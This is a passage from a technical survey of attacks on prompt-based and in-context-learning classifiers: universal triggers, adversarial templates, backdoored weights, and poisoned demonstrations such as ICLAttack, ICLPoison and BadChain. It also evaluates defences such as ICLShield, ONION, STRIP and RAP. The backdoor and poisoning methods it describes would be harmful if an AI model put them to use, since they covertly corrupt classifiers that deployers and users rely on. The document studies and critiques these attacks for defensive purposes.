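The first two columns use position-sensitive triggers found on RoBERTa-large, and the last column uses a different search. Results on individual tasks differ a good deal from the average. On film reviews, for example, the five-token triggers succeeded 62.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for random phrases.

The template matters just as much. On news topics, the five-token triggers averaged 43.9% across four templates, with a spread of ±38.3 points, so they probably worked nearly every time with some templates and hardly at all with others. Templates with only a blank were more vulnerable than those with a short hand-written phrase.

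Xu and colleagues describe the triggers' transfer to BERT-large as strong, but this is hard to judge without a test of random words. On film reviews, the three-token triggers succeeded 57.3% of the time on BERT and 33.4% on RoBERTa, the model used to find them. A phrase tailored to one model should not normally work better on another, so the BERT classifier may simply have been easier to disrupt with any random words.

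The attack on a clean model succeeded less often as Xu and colleagues gave the classifier more training examples per class, but their planted backdoors barely weakened.

### Whether prompting is the cause

The last column of the table seems to show that ordinary fine-tuning is much safer. A fine-tuned classifier has no blank, so Xu and colleagues searched for phrases that moved the head's input vector as far as possible in the pre-trained model. After fine-tuning, these phrases hardly did better than random words. They point out that fine-tuning itself moves the vector a long way, so a phrase chosen beforehand is less relevant.

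This comparison changes the search along with the classifier. Against a prompted classifier, the attacker optimises the word predictions at the blank, which the classifier will use directly. Against a fine-tuned one, the search rewards moving a vector in any direction, although the vector can move far without crossing the boundary between two classes, and that boundary doesn't exist until the user trains the head. The result shows that AToP's kind of search suits prompting, but not how vulnerable a fine-tuned classifier would be to a search designed for it.

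The random phrases are better evidence against prompting, because they involve no search. Five random words changed 17.7% of the prompted classifiers' correct predictions and 7.0% of the fine-tuned ones', although the two kinds had almost the same average accuracy (83.8% and 82.9%). But Xu and colleagues don't state how many examples the fine-tuned classifiers had. They also put the phrase between the text and the template, where it probably affects the model's prediction for the blank more than it would elsewhere. Prompting may well make a few-shot classifier more sensitive to stray words, but establishing this would require training both kinds on the same examples, inserting phrases in the same places and running the search on the finished classifiers.

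The original universal-trigger method, from 2019, searches for a trigger using the finished classifier. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a conventional sentiment classifier, and three added words cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. So a classifier doesn't need a template to be vulnerable to a universal trigger. Prompting, however, lets the attacker prepare the trigger without ever querying the target.

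### Triggers that sound natural

Many of AToP's phrases look like debris from a web page, which makes them easy to notice. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, added a second term to the search, which now minimises

L(t) − α × average of p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The new term favors phrases in which each token is likely given the tokens before it, and α sets the term's weight. When α = 0, the method is the same as AToP.

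On the same six tasks, LinkPrompt's best success rates were all above 70%, and three were close to 100%. But these rates use the best value of α for each task, which an attacker who doesn't know the task can't choose. Taking the best of several settings also gives LinkPrompt more opportunities than AToP, which has only one setting, to reach a high rate by chance.

On BERT-large, again with triggers found on RoBERTa-large, three-token LinkPrompt triggers succeeded less often than AToP's. Averaged over the six tasks, LinkPrompt's success rate was 38.4% to 43.9%, depending on α, against 60.8% for AToP. With five tokens, LinkPrompt was slightly ahead, at 47.6% to 50.0% against 44.9%. Xu and Wang also added triggers to inputs for GPT-3.5 and reported success rates between 23.8% and 64.2%. The highest rate was for fake news, where the model was only 54.9% accurate without triggers, and they give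 no figures for random phrases on this model.

ChatGPT judged LinkPrompt's triggers more natural than AToP's in 52% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the task and trigger length. Xu and Wang acknowledge that human raters still found them unnatural. The search makes each trigger coherent in itself but not with the text around it, so a film review might end with something like an unrelated headline. The human ratings don't settle whether software that filters out odd words would catch the triggers.

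Arockiaraj and colleagues went further by restricting triggers to common grammatical patterns and penalising phrases to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. Their three-word triggers cut accuracy to 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative reviews. But the triggers they list are strong insults or praise. A positive review that opens with three insults is no longer clearly positive, so a classifier that changes its answer may be right. Even a common negative adjective, chosen without a search and repeated three times, reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 37.8%.

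Triggers can also mislead fact-checking models. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a search for triggers that make such a model misjudge whether evidence supports a claim. Eight of the 18 best triggers were negation words, which can reverse a claim's meaning when placed before it. Effective triggers were harder to find when the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning.

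### Searching for a bad template

*PromptAttack* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) attacks the template and leaves the input unchanged. It reverses AutoPrompt, which uses gradients to find template words that make the correct label more likely. The template has five slots between the input and the blank. The attack collects the 100 tokens that should lower the probability of the correct label most, then fills the slots by beam search or by replacing tokens at random positions.

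On the SST-2 film reviews, RoBERTa-large was 89.8% accurate with an AutoPrompt template, but only 42.4% accurate with an attacker's template found by random replacement and 33.0% with one found by beam search. When the attacker had only 100 labelled examples per class, accuracy on three sets of reviews fell to between 40.5% and 49.3%.

The test sets contained equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so guessing would score 50%, and most of the bad templates reduced the classifier to about that level. The 33.0% is more surprising, because it means the classifier still distinguished the two classes but usually gave the wrong one, so swapping its label words would raise its accuracy to 67.0%.

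Shi and colleagues don't report results for templates made of random words, so it isn't clear how much of the damage the search caused. Their random-replacement version also chooses the final template by its accuracy on the test set, which exaggerates the effect. The damage would also be easy to notice, because on 32 labelled examples a user could expect 11 to 16 correct answers instead of about 29.

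### COVER

PromptAttack needs the model's weights. COVER, the attack by Tan and colleagues, needs only the label that the classifier outputs. For each input that the classifier gets right, it proceeds as follows:

1. It tries the two altered templates that have worked most often on earlier inputs.
2. If neither works, it adds a negative word after the template's verb and further negative words around the template.
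3. If the answer is still correct, it makes random edits, such as misspelling a word, swapping two words or moving the blank. It stops when the answer changes or when it reaches the limit of 30 rounds.

Tan and colleagues tuned three models on eight examples per class. The table shows average accuracy with undamaged templates, followed by the attack's success rate on each model, in percent:

| Task | Clean accuracy | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
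|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 83.0 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 79.2 | 94.9 | 92.3 | 96.1 |
| Amazon reviews (disinformation) | 71.8 | 100 | 98.0 | 95.8 |
| Computer-generated reviews | 62.5 | 100 | 98.5 | 91.8 |
| Hate speech | 70.5 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 27.7 |
| Toxic comments | 74.2 | 86.4 | 77.2 | 31.7 |
| Spam (Enron) | 76.6 | 96.7 | 99.4 | 93.8 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100 | 97.4 |

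They report averages of 96%, 94.1% and 75.3% for the three models. The last figure doesn't match their own results, which average 79.3%.

Some of this success comes from the number of attempts. If each edit had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 30 edits would succeed on 95.8% of inputs. COVER's edits aren't independent, because they accumulate in the same template, but a rate near 96% doesn't require any single edit to be very damaging.

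Some of the attack's success comes from weak classifiers. With two equally common classes, a classifier that reliably classified a quarter of the inputs correctly and chose at random for the rest would be 62.5% accurate, and 60% of its correct answers would be due to chance. Almost any disturbance could change those answers. Low clean accuracy doesn't explain all of the attack's success, since the attack was also nearly perfect on SST-2, where the classifiers were 83.0% accurate.

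A more basic problem is that the negative words can change which completion is correct. For example, a positive review might be paired with the template "The sentiment is ____" and a verbalizer that maps "good" to positive and "bad" to negative. COVER might change the template to "The sentiment is little ____". "Little bad" now describes the review more accurately than "little good", so a model that understood the sentence should switch to "bad". The verbalizer would then label the review negative. The model hasn't made a mistake here, because its completion fits the new template and the label is wrong only because the attacker left the verbalizer unchanged.

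A misspelled word in the template is different because it doesn't change the question, so a changed answer is a real error. Tan and colleagues don't separate the two cases. Every attack that needs new edits begins with the negative words, so these words may account for most of the successes. A deployer therefore can't use the figures to judge how well a classifier handles typing errors in its template.

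### Who could change the template

COVER's attacker has to see the model's answer to each input and keep rewriting the deployer's template until the answer is wrong. Anyone who can do this could also replace the answer directly.

The best argument for this research is that deployers don't always write their own templates. They may copy one from a public collection, download it with a model, or have software assemble it at run time, partly from strangers' documents and messages. An outsider could then control some of the wording without breaking into anything.

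When users copy or download a template, the attacker has to choose one wording in advance for all inputs. COVER's success rates don't apply here because they depend on adjusting the template to each input. A fixed template from PromptAttack would work, but its user would see accuracy collapse at the first test. To escape notice, a harmful template has to perform normally on most inputs and fail only where the attacker wants. Ordinary words that do this are probably hard to find unless the attacker has also tampered with the model.

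Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *TARGET*, asked GPT-4 for templates in a normal tone and in an emphatic one, such as a template that calls something "unequivocally" good or bad. They then trained a model on 10,000 film reviews or emails to give the target label with six emphatic templates and the correct label with 40 normal ones. After a user tuned this model on 16 examples per class, the same six templates produced the target label 99.6% to 100% of the time, averaged over five datasets.

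The attack also worked, to varying degrees, with emphatic templates the model had not seen. With five new templates to choose from, the average success rate was 98.4% on BERT-large, 81.7% on ALBERT-large (a compact relative of BERT) and 50.2% on RoBERTa-large. On Amazon reviews, RoBERTa-large gave the target label only 18.3% of the time. Training on several variants of each emphatic template raised RoBERTa-large's average success rate to 93.2%. Giving the user more examples weakened the attack.

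TARGET is a backdoor with the template as its trigger, so it shows little about clean models. It also requires someone to put the emphatic template in place after the user has downloaded the model. If the user chooses an emphatic wording by chance, the result depends on the model. A single new emphatic template led to the target label 79.9% of the time on BERT-large, which an owner would probably notice, but only 34.1% of the time on RoBERTa-large. It would be a much more realistic danger if an outsider could trigger the backdoor by ending a message with an emphatic sentence, with the user's normal template after it, but Tan and colleagues didn't test this.

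When software builds a prompt partly from strangers' text, the template and the input become harder to distinguish. One of COVER's edits puts a negative word immediately before the template, and any reviewer can do the same by ending a review with that word. An attacker can then achieve this kind of template corruption through the input, and the risk depends on how much damage a stranger's text can do from inside the prompt.

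### Hostile text in newer models

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, edited separate parts of longer prompts for five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3. Their edits resemble COVER's (stray characters, synonyms, missing words and rewritten sentences), but they also tried deleting a whole part. The reported success rates look less alarming when compared with those for the control edits, which avoided the meaningful parts of the prompt.

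Stray characters in the main instruction had an average attack success rate of 60.4%, compared with 54.2% for the same edit in the control condition. The measure counts any failed answer as a successful attack, apparently including answers that would have been wrong without an edit. This suggests that the stray characters accounted for about six percentage points of the success rate. Editing the role description ("You are a medical expert") had a slightly lower success rate than the control.

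Deleting the instruction had the largest effect (84.7%, against 61.4% for the control), though failure is to be expected when the model is no longer told its task. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that changes of meaning do more harm than surface noise, but in the instruction, using synonyms (59.7%) or rewriting sentences (59.9%) did no more harm than adding stray characters.

Phrases found by search do far more damage. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, looked for one phrase per model that would harm its answers on any task. Their method resembles AToP in using no labels and no information about the target task. For an instruction x, let ŷ be the token with which the model would most likely begin its answer. The score of a phrase z is

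log p(ŷ | x) − log p(ŷ | x with z added)

which is large when the phrase makes the model's usual first token much less likely. A small language model, trained to raise this score, proposes the phrases. Wu and colleagues then added the best one to the end of every question in nine benchmarks. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with these average results:

| Change to the prompt | Change in benchmark score (points) |
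|---|---|
| Fixed phrase from this search | −40.2 |
| Fixed phrase from a search designed to elicit harmful answers (GCG) | −24.3 |
| Tampering with the system prompt | −19.1 |
| Hand-written distractions | −12.1 |
| Typing errors, synonyms and similar edits (PromptBench) | −6.5 |
| Universal triggers from the 2019 method | +0.4 |

The hand-written distractions and the PromptBench edits had an advantage, because Wu and colleagues picked the most harmful one for each model and benchmark. Even so, the PromptBench edits lowered scores by only 6.5 points. The 2019 triggers didn't lower them at all, so adding a strange phrase isn't harmful in itself. The harm evidently depends a great deal on what the search optimises.

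The size of the effect depends on the model and on chance in the search. The average loss was 66.5 points for Qwen2.5 and 20.5 for Llama 3.1. Using a different small model to propose phrases reduced the overall average loss to as little as 11.6 points.

Much of the damage also wouldn't let an attacker control a label. In a sample of Qwen2.5's failures, 88.0% of the answers broke off almost immediately, and 96.8% of Mistral's failures were long and off topic. Software that expects a class label would probably reject both kinds. But 61.2% of Llama 3.1's failures were wrong answers in the proper form, which a program would accept.

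In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe that needs no training examples and always returns a valid label. A developer writes a question with a fixed set of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer when given a text. The question and the text are sent in separate fields, so an outsider can't change the template.

Instructions hidden in the text, such as a request to answer "no", didn't change any correct answers in 10,240 paired tests. An adaptive search was much more effective, and it needs only the probabilities that Jev returns, not the weights. It starts with a short suffix, randomly changes words and keeps the versions that lower the average probability of the correct answer on ten documents. Liu and colleagues also banned words related to the subject of the question, so a suffix for "Is this about sports?" can't mention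 a team. The correct answer should therefore stay the same, which avoids the main objection to COVER.

On nine datasets, one suffix per dataset changed 43% of correct, confident answers about new documents from "yes" to "no". The rate ranged from 10% on news articles to 67% on patents. A neutral note of the same kind changed none. Each document was tested with only one suffix, so the 43% doesn't include the benefit of trying three, as AToP's 49.9% does.

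Many of the suffixes are questions about whether the negative answer is accurate, so they concern the decision rather than the document. The exact wording matters, because every shortened or rearranged version that Liu and colleagues tried changed at most 4% of answers. Finding a suffix can take up to 50,000 queries (5,000 candidates, each tested on ten documents), which a company might notice if they all came from one customer.

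The attacker doesn't have to send those queries to the eventual target. On average, a suffix found on one dataset changed 18% of answers on another dataset with a different question. The most effective suffix, found on computer science papers, changed 90% to 100% of answers on five other datasets, whose questions included whether a news story is about sport and whether a patent is about chemistry. Xu and colleagues had found the same weakness in classifiers that different users trained from one public model. Jev's customers share even more than those users did, because they all use the same weights and only the question changes.

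Rewording the question gave little protection. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to treat the text as untrusted and ignore any commands in it, but the attack was no weaker for five of the nine suffixes.

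## Poisoned examples inside the prompt

In-context learning puts the labelled examples in the prompt as demonstrations instead of training on them. This adds one term, S, to the earlier formula for a prompt-based classifier:

label = V(f(S, T(x); θ))

where S is the list of demonstrations. An attacker who controls S can influence the label without altering the weights θ, which exposes even models that a company offers only through an API. The poison lasts only as long as the prompt. Replacing the demonstrations removes it, whereas a backdoor in the weights stays until somebody retrains or discards the model.

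A deployer can easily read a fixed prompt with a dozen demonstrations, but the system's users usually can't. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) give the example of a spam filter run by a third party, where users submit messages and never see the demonstrations. Other systems draw new demonstrations for each input from a large pool, so nobody reads them all. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who controls part of such a pool and doesn't know the deployer's model, template or number of demonstrations.

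### A backdoor that has to work with any prompt

An attacker can also leave the demonstrations alone and tamper with the model that reads them. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, designed a backdoor for this situation. It has to work with whatever template, label words and demonstrations the user chooses, and the model must still perform other tasks. They fine-tuned three models on clean and triggered examples of one task, minimising

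loss on these examples + λ‖θ̂ − θ‖

where θ̂ stands for the tampered weights, θ for the original ones, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the original. They then tested each model with four clean demonstrations, using a template and label words that the attacker hadn't trained on. The table gives the success rate for the backdoored model and then for the untampered one, in percent:

| Task | GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | GPT-J, 6 billion |
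|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 48 / 31 | 99 / 4 | 100 / 3 |
| News topics (AG News) | 62 / 34 | 90 / 40 | 59 / 10 |
| Encyclopaedia entries (DBPedia) | 2 / 1 | 9 / 1 | 81 / 3 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 59 / 1 | 37 / 0 | 100 / 2 |

On film reviews, the tampered models were 84% to 91% accurate. The two smaller ones were more accurate than before, because the attacker's clean examples had also taught them the task. GPT-J gave the target label more than 90% of the time with each of 12 unfamiliar prompts, while the smaller models' rates varied more. Kandpal and colleagues conclude that backdoors in larger models are more robust to the choice of prompt, but they tested this only on film reviews. On news topics, the attack's success rate on the largest model is the lowest in the table.

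The backdoor sometimes made the model worse at other tasks. GPT-J's score for translating German into English fell from 28.5 to 11.8 after the film-review attack. A user might notice such a drop when trying the model on other tasks, but not when testing only the target task. The prompts with the highest accuracy also tended to have the highest attack success, so trying several wordings and keeping the most accurate one is likely to strengthen the backdoor.

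Users with access to the weights could remove this backdoor with a little further training. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, 500 steps of training on books reduced the success rate from 97% to 6%, the same as in the untampered model. Training on Wikipedia text instead left the rate at 37%. For users with only API access, the one option that helped was to insert the trigger into the demonstrations and keep their correct labels, which requires knowing the trigger. The backdoor worked less often as more demonstrations contained the trigger, although this effect was weaker in larger models.

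### How a correct label can carry a false rule

Attacks through the demonstrations themselves exploit an ambiguity that is easy to see in a small prompt. Here [T] stands for a neutral phrase that has nothing to do with the quality of a film:

| Text in the prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| The plot held me to the end. | positive |
| The jokes fell flat. [T] | negative |
| A warm and clever film. | positive |
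| Nobody on screen seemed awake. [T] | negative |
| The second hour drags. | negative |
| A delight from start to finish. [T] | ____ |

All five labels are correct. They fit the intended rule, which is to judge the sentiment, but they fit a second rule equally well, which is to answer "negative" if [T] is present and otherwise judge the sentiment. The two rules give different answers only for the last line. A positive demonstration containing [T] would rule out the second rule, so the attacker includes none.

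ICLAttack, the method of Zhao and colleagues, used about 10 to 12 demonstrations in the prompt, four to six of which contained a trigger. A second version leaves the texts unchanged and uses a different template as the trigger, as ProAttack does in training data.

On film reviews, the first version succeeded between 85.2% and 99.8% of the time on five OPT models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed within about two points of its level with clean demonstrations. When the trigger appeared in the input but not in the demonstrations, the three smallest models gave the target label at most 2.6% of the time, so the demonstrations caused nearly all of the effect.

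The results on OLID, the dataset of offensive tweets, are less convincing. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on the same five models, but their accuracy was only 72% to 76%. About 72% of the tweets in OLID's test set are inoffensive, and "not offensive" was the target label. A classifier that labeled every tweet "not offensive" would therefore have had an accuracy of about 72% and an attack success rate of 100%.

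The attack's success depends heavily on the trigger's position. On the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when the trigger sentence was at the end of each text, 36.2% when it was at the start, and 19.8% when it was at random positions. A trigger at the end comes just before the label, so the model may be copying a local pattern more than inferring a rule about reviews. An attacker who can't place text at the end of the input would succeed much less often than the headline figures indicate.

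*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) had already found that models can learn such shortcuts from correctly labelled demonstrations. In a test with eight demonstrations, accuracy fell more when one contained the trigger than when four did. ICLAttack, by contrast, became more effective with more poisoned demonstrations. The difference suggests that the particular examples matter as well as their number.

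### Whether larger models are more susceptible

Tang and colleagues also concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their evidence is mixed. They used four demonstrations and measured how far accuracy fell when the trigger appeared in texts with a different correct label. With a trigger word, the average fall over four datasets was 8.8 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and 18.9 points for the 13-billion one. With a trigger sentence, it was 29.6 and 32.9 points, so size made little difference. The smallest GPT-2 model was hardly affected by either trigger on film reviews, but its accuracy was 50% to begin with, and a model that can't learn the real task from demonstrations may not learn a false rule either.

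More recent tests of ICLAttack point the other way for the strongest models. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, repeated the attack on film reviews while developing a defence. Each pair of figures is accuracy followed by success rate, in percent:

| Model | Zhao and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 83.0 / 97.9 | 77.4 / 33.7 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 90.3 / 98.4 | 89.8 / 71.7 |
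| OPT, 66 billion | 93.4 / 98.2 | 87.6 / 100 |
| Falcon, 180 billion | 94.5 / 86.6 | Not tested |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Not tested | 92.6 / 93.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Not tested | 94.7 / 47.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Not tested | 95.4 / 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 98.4 / 7.2 |

The number of parameters explains little here. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are almost the same size, but the attack worked half as often on the newer model, and it barely worked on the two OpenAI models. The attack can also be unstable on a single model, as the large gap between the two GPT-Neo results shows. Zhao and colleagues reported a success rate of 92.7% on GPT-4, but that test involved writing summaries, and they changed the labels and added biased instructions, so it isn't evidence that correctly labelled demonstrations would mislead GPT-4.

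Capable models may be more vulnerable than weaker ones when the demonstrations contain reasoning. *BadChain* (2024) adds a step to worked solutions so that the model inserts the same step when it sees the trigger. The average success rate was 97.0% on GPT-4 and 76.6% on Llama 2, counting any answer that contained the planted step, even if the final result was not the one the attacker wanted. When Ren and colleagues ran the attack on arithmetic problems, the step appeared in 86.3% of the smaller Llama 2 model's answers, but only 8.3% ended with the attacker's result. For Llama 3, the figures were 98.3% and 69.1%. Reaching the attacker's result takes some skill at arithmetic, which can make a better model more vulnerable.

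Susceptibility therefore depends on what the demonstrations teach. Simple cues seem to mislead better models less. *DecodingTrust* (2023) likewise found that accidental patterns in demonstrations misled GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4 when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

### Demonstrations that make the classifier worse

ICLPoison, the attack by He and colleagues, is meant to lower accuracy on every input and has no trigger or target label. The attacker keeps each demonstration's label and edits its text by replacing up to five words with synonyms, replacing up to five characters, or adding up to five tokens.

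To choose the edits, the attacker runs an openly available model on the demonstration x followed by a stand-in query. At each layer l, the model computes a vector h_l for the last token, which reflects what it has picked up about the task. The attack looks for an edited text x′ that maximises

min over l of ‖ h_l(x)/‖h_l(x)‖ − h_l(x′)/‖h_l(x′)‖ ‖

Dividing by the lengths makes the layers comparable. Taking the minimum forces the edit to disturb every layer, because He and colleagues found that adding noise to all layers did more harm than adding it to one.

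They used five demonstrations per prompt, all of them poisoned in the main tests. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Model and task | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion), film reviews | 88.6 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), news topics | 73.2 | 57.0 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-3.5, film reviews | 93.8 | 89.7 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 74.2 |
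| GPT-4, film reviews | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 82.3 |

An accuracy of 18.5% is far below the 50% that guessing gives on a two-class task, so either the model reliably reversed its answers or many of its outputs weren't valid labels. The second explanation seems more likely because accuracy also fell to between 10% and 20% on tasks with three and four classes. If so, the deployer would see the failure immediately, and forcing the model to choose between the labels might recover some of the lost accuracy. He and colleagues report only accuracy, which isn't enough to confirm this explanation. They also didn't try random edits of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the search.

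The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are more informative about a realistic attacker, because the edits came from Llama 2. On film reviews, the two models lost 9 to 20 points, much less than Llama 2 did but still more than the loss from random labels.

An attacker who controls only part of the pool of examples does less harm. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, Llama 2's accuracy on film reviews fell by a little over 7 points. With five examples drawn at random for each prompt, about 41% of prompts (1 − 0.9⁵) contain at least one poisoned example, so the average loss in those prompts was about 17 points.

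*Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) also reports that altered demonstrations can mislead a model about inputs the attacker has never seen, and that using more demonstrations can make the problem worse. *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (2023) stresses that such attacks have an advantage over backdoors because they don't need access to the input.

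Having GPT-4 paraphrase the poisoned demonstrations almost eliminated the effect of the added tokens, raising Llama 2's accuracy on film reviews from 20.4% to 80.2%. Paraphrasing was much less effective against poisoning with synonyms, where accuracy rose only to 52.1%, probably because the paraphrase kept the altered meaning.

### Adding clean demonstrations

A deployer who has some trusted examples can add them to the prompt. ICLShield, the defence by Ren and colleagues, rests on a simplified model in which the demonstrations S support both the real task and a backdoor rule. Under its assumptions,

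success rate ≤ 1 / (1 + R), where R = P(task | S) / P(backdoor | S)

Each clean demonstration multiplies R by the probability of its label under the real task divided by the label's probability under the backdoor rule. If R starts at 0.25, the limit is 80%. Six clean demonstrations that each multiply R by 1.5 raise it to 2.85 and lower the limit to 26%.

In the small prompt above, however, an ordinary review without [T] has the same label under both rules, so adding it would leave R unchanged. ICLShield therefore selects half of its examples for their similarity to the poisoned prompt and half for the model's confidence in their correct labels. On the smallest GPT-Neo model, this cut the attack's success rate on film reviews from 92.2% to 36.0%. But randomly chosen clean examples cut it to about 45%, so models evidently don't weigh the two rules exactly as the theory assumes.

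ICLShield's effect on attack success and accuracy varied between models. On Llama 3, attack success fell from 47.6% to 17.2% with almost no loss of accuracy. On the largest OPT model, attack success was still 76.4%, and accuracy dropped from 87.6% to 68.6%. A deployer with enough clean examples could discard the suspect demonstrations and use only the clean ones, so ICLShield makes most sense where the deployer can add to a prompt but can't control the rest of it.

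Clean demonstrations can also counteract a backdoor in the weights. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave backdoored versions of Llama 2 five clean demonstrations per class. On film reviews, the success rate of a rare-word trigger fell from 99.1% to 17.3%, or to 10.3% when each demonstration included an explanation of its label written by ChatGPT. The success rate of a trigger sentence fell only to 60.0%, or 52.9% with explanations. When the task was to classify questions by type, a trigger sentence's success rate fell from 100% to 2.0%, while accuracy dropped from 96.8% to 91.2%. That task has six classes, so its prompts contained 30 demonstrations instead of 10, which may have helped. A few clean demonstrations do not guarantee protection, since the backdoors of Kandpal and colleagues often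 worked despite four of them.

*Critical-CoT* (2026) includes a defence against planted reasoning steps. A second model checks the demonstration for steps the problem doesn't require, then solves the problem without using the demonstration. This defence suits an attack like *BadChain*, but ICLAttack's demonstrations contain no wrong step, and a classifier that ignores its demonstrations loses whatever it would have learned from them.

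According to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), Yu and colleagues found that retrieving demonstrations automatically helps against altered inputs but may make a model more vulnerable to altered demonstrations. One plausible reason is that retrieval by similarity will tend to pick poisoned examples when the input contains the same trigger. Their remedy, DARD, adds deliberately altered examples to the retrieval pool and needs no training.

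### What carries over from trained classifiers

In prompts, as in trained few-shot classifiers, examples with correct labels can still be unsafe, and a template can act as a trigger. On film reviews, the template version of ICLAttack succeeded 89.8% to 100% of the time on the five OPT models. A deployer can use the same simple check in both cases by looking for any phrase or wording that occurs with only one label.

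Clean data may affect backdoors differently in training and in prompts. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can strengthen a backdoor during training, whereas extra clean demonstrations usually weakened one in the experiments above. The conditions differed too much to show that prompting itself reverses the effect. A direct test would use the same poisoned examples once for training and once as demonstrations for the same model. None of these experiments did this. BERT-family models would suit such a test poorly because they gain so little from demonstrations.

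Zhao and colleagues also didn't measure how often phrases similar to the trigger set off their attack, although such false triggering was a serious weakness of ProAttack. There is little evidence on current models. GPT-4o and Llama 3, the newest models in these tests of text classification, are several generations old, and some recent work studies other kinds of data. For instance, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) plants triggers and flips labels in the example rows given to models that classify tables.

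## Detecting triggered inputs with few clean examples

A deployer who can't rule out a backdoor can still screen incoming inputs. A detector computes a suspicion score for each input and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. Its false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs it lets through, and its false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so neither rate alone is enough to judge a detector.

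False rejections matter because triggered inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages contain a trigger. A detector with a false acceptance rate of 2% and a false rejection rate of 5% catches 98 of them but also flags 4,995 harmless messages.

The deployer has to set the threshold using clean examples, which is difficult with only 32. Allowing 5% false rejections means flagging one or two of the 32. If the deployer sets the threshold at the second most suspicious example's score, the actual false rejection rate will be between about 1% and 14% for nine in ten random samples of 32. With 2,000 examples, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

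### ONION, STRIP and RAP

ONION, from Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, assumes that a trigger makes text less fluent. It uses GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the whole input, p₀, and the perplexity pᵢ after deleting word i. The suspicion score of the word is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A rare word inserted into a film review makes the text much less predictable, so deleting it gives a large positive score. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. This makes it more a filter than a detector, and later papers count a triggered input as accepted if it still gets the target label after filtering.

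Qi and colleagues tested ONION against a rare-word trigger in BERT on the SST-2 film reviews. ONION removed the trigger from 690 of 912 reviews, and the attack then succeeded 18.1% of the time. The trigger remained in the other 222 reviews, where the attack always succeeded. ONION worked less well against a trigger sentence, because the sentence is fluent, and the success rate fell only from 100% to 75.6%.

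STRIP assumes that a triggered prediction stays fixed when the rest of the input changes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, developed it for images, and Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, adapted it to text. The text version makes 100 copies of the input and replaces 70% of the words in each with distinctive words from other texts. It then computes the average entropy

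H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ log₂ yᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾

where N is the number of copies and yᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the probability of class i for copy n. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 1, and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 has an entropy of 0.08. STRIP flags inputs with a low average, because the classifier remains confident about them however much the text changes.

On long film reviews, STRIP had a false acceptance rate of 2.05% at a false rejection rate of 3%, but the trigger was seven words scattered through the review. When 70% of the words are replaced, at least one of the seven trigger words survives in about 92% of copies, while a one-word trigger would survive in only 30%.

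RAP, from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, assumes that a triggered prediction resists a disturbance that would weaken an ordinary one. The deployer first chooses the class that an attacker would probably target, such as "not spam". RAP then takes a rare word r and trains only that word's input vector, so that for clean examples x of the protected class

0.1 ≤ p(x) − p(x with r added) ≤ 0.3

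where p is the probability of the class. If adding r to a new input lowers the probability by less than a threshold, RAP flags the input. This takes two runs of the classifier, while ONION needs a run of GPT-2 for every word.

Yang and colleagues compared the three methods on fully trained BERT classifiers, with 2,000 clean validation examples for IMDB and 8,000 for Twitter. These are the false acceptance rates, in percent, with about 1% false rejections:

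| Dataset and trigger | ONION | STRIP | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), rare word | 7.7 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), sentence | 99.2 | 27.8 | 1.4 |
| Abusive posts (Twitter), rare word | 52.2 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| Abusive posts (Twitter), sentence | 93.6 | 29.9 | 0.0 |

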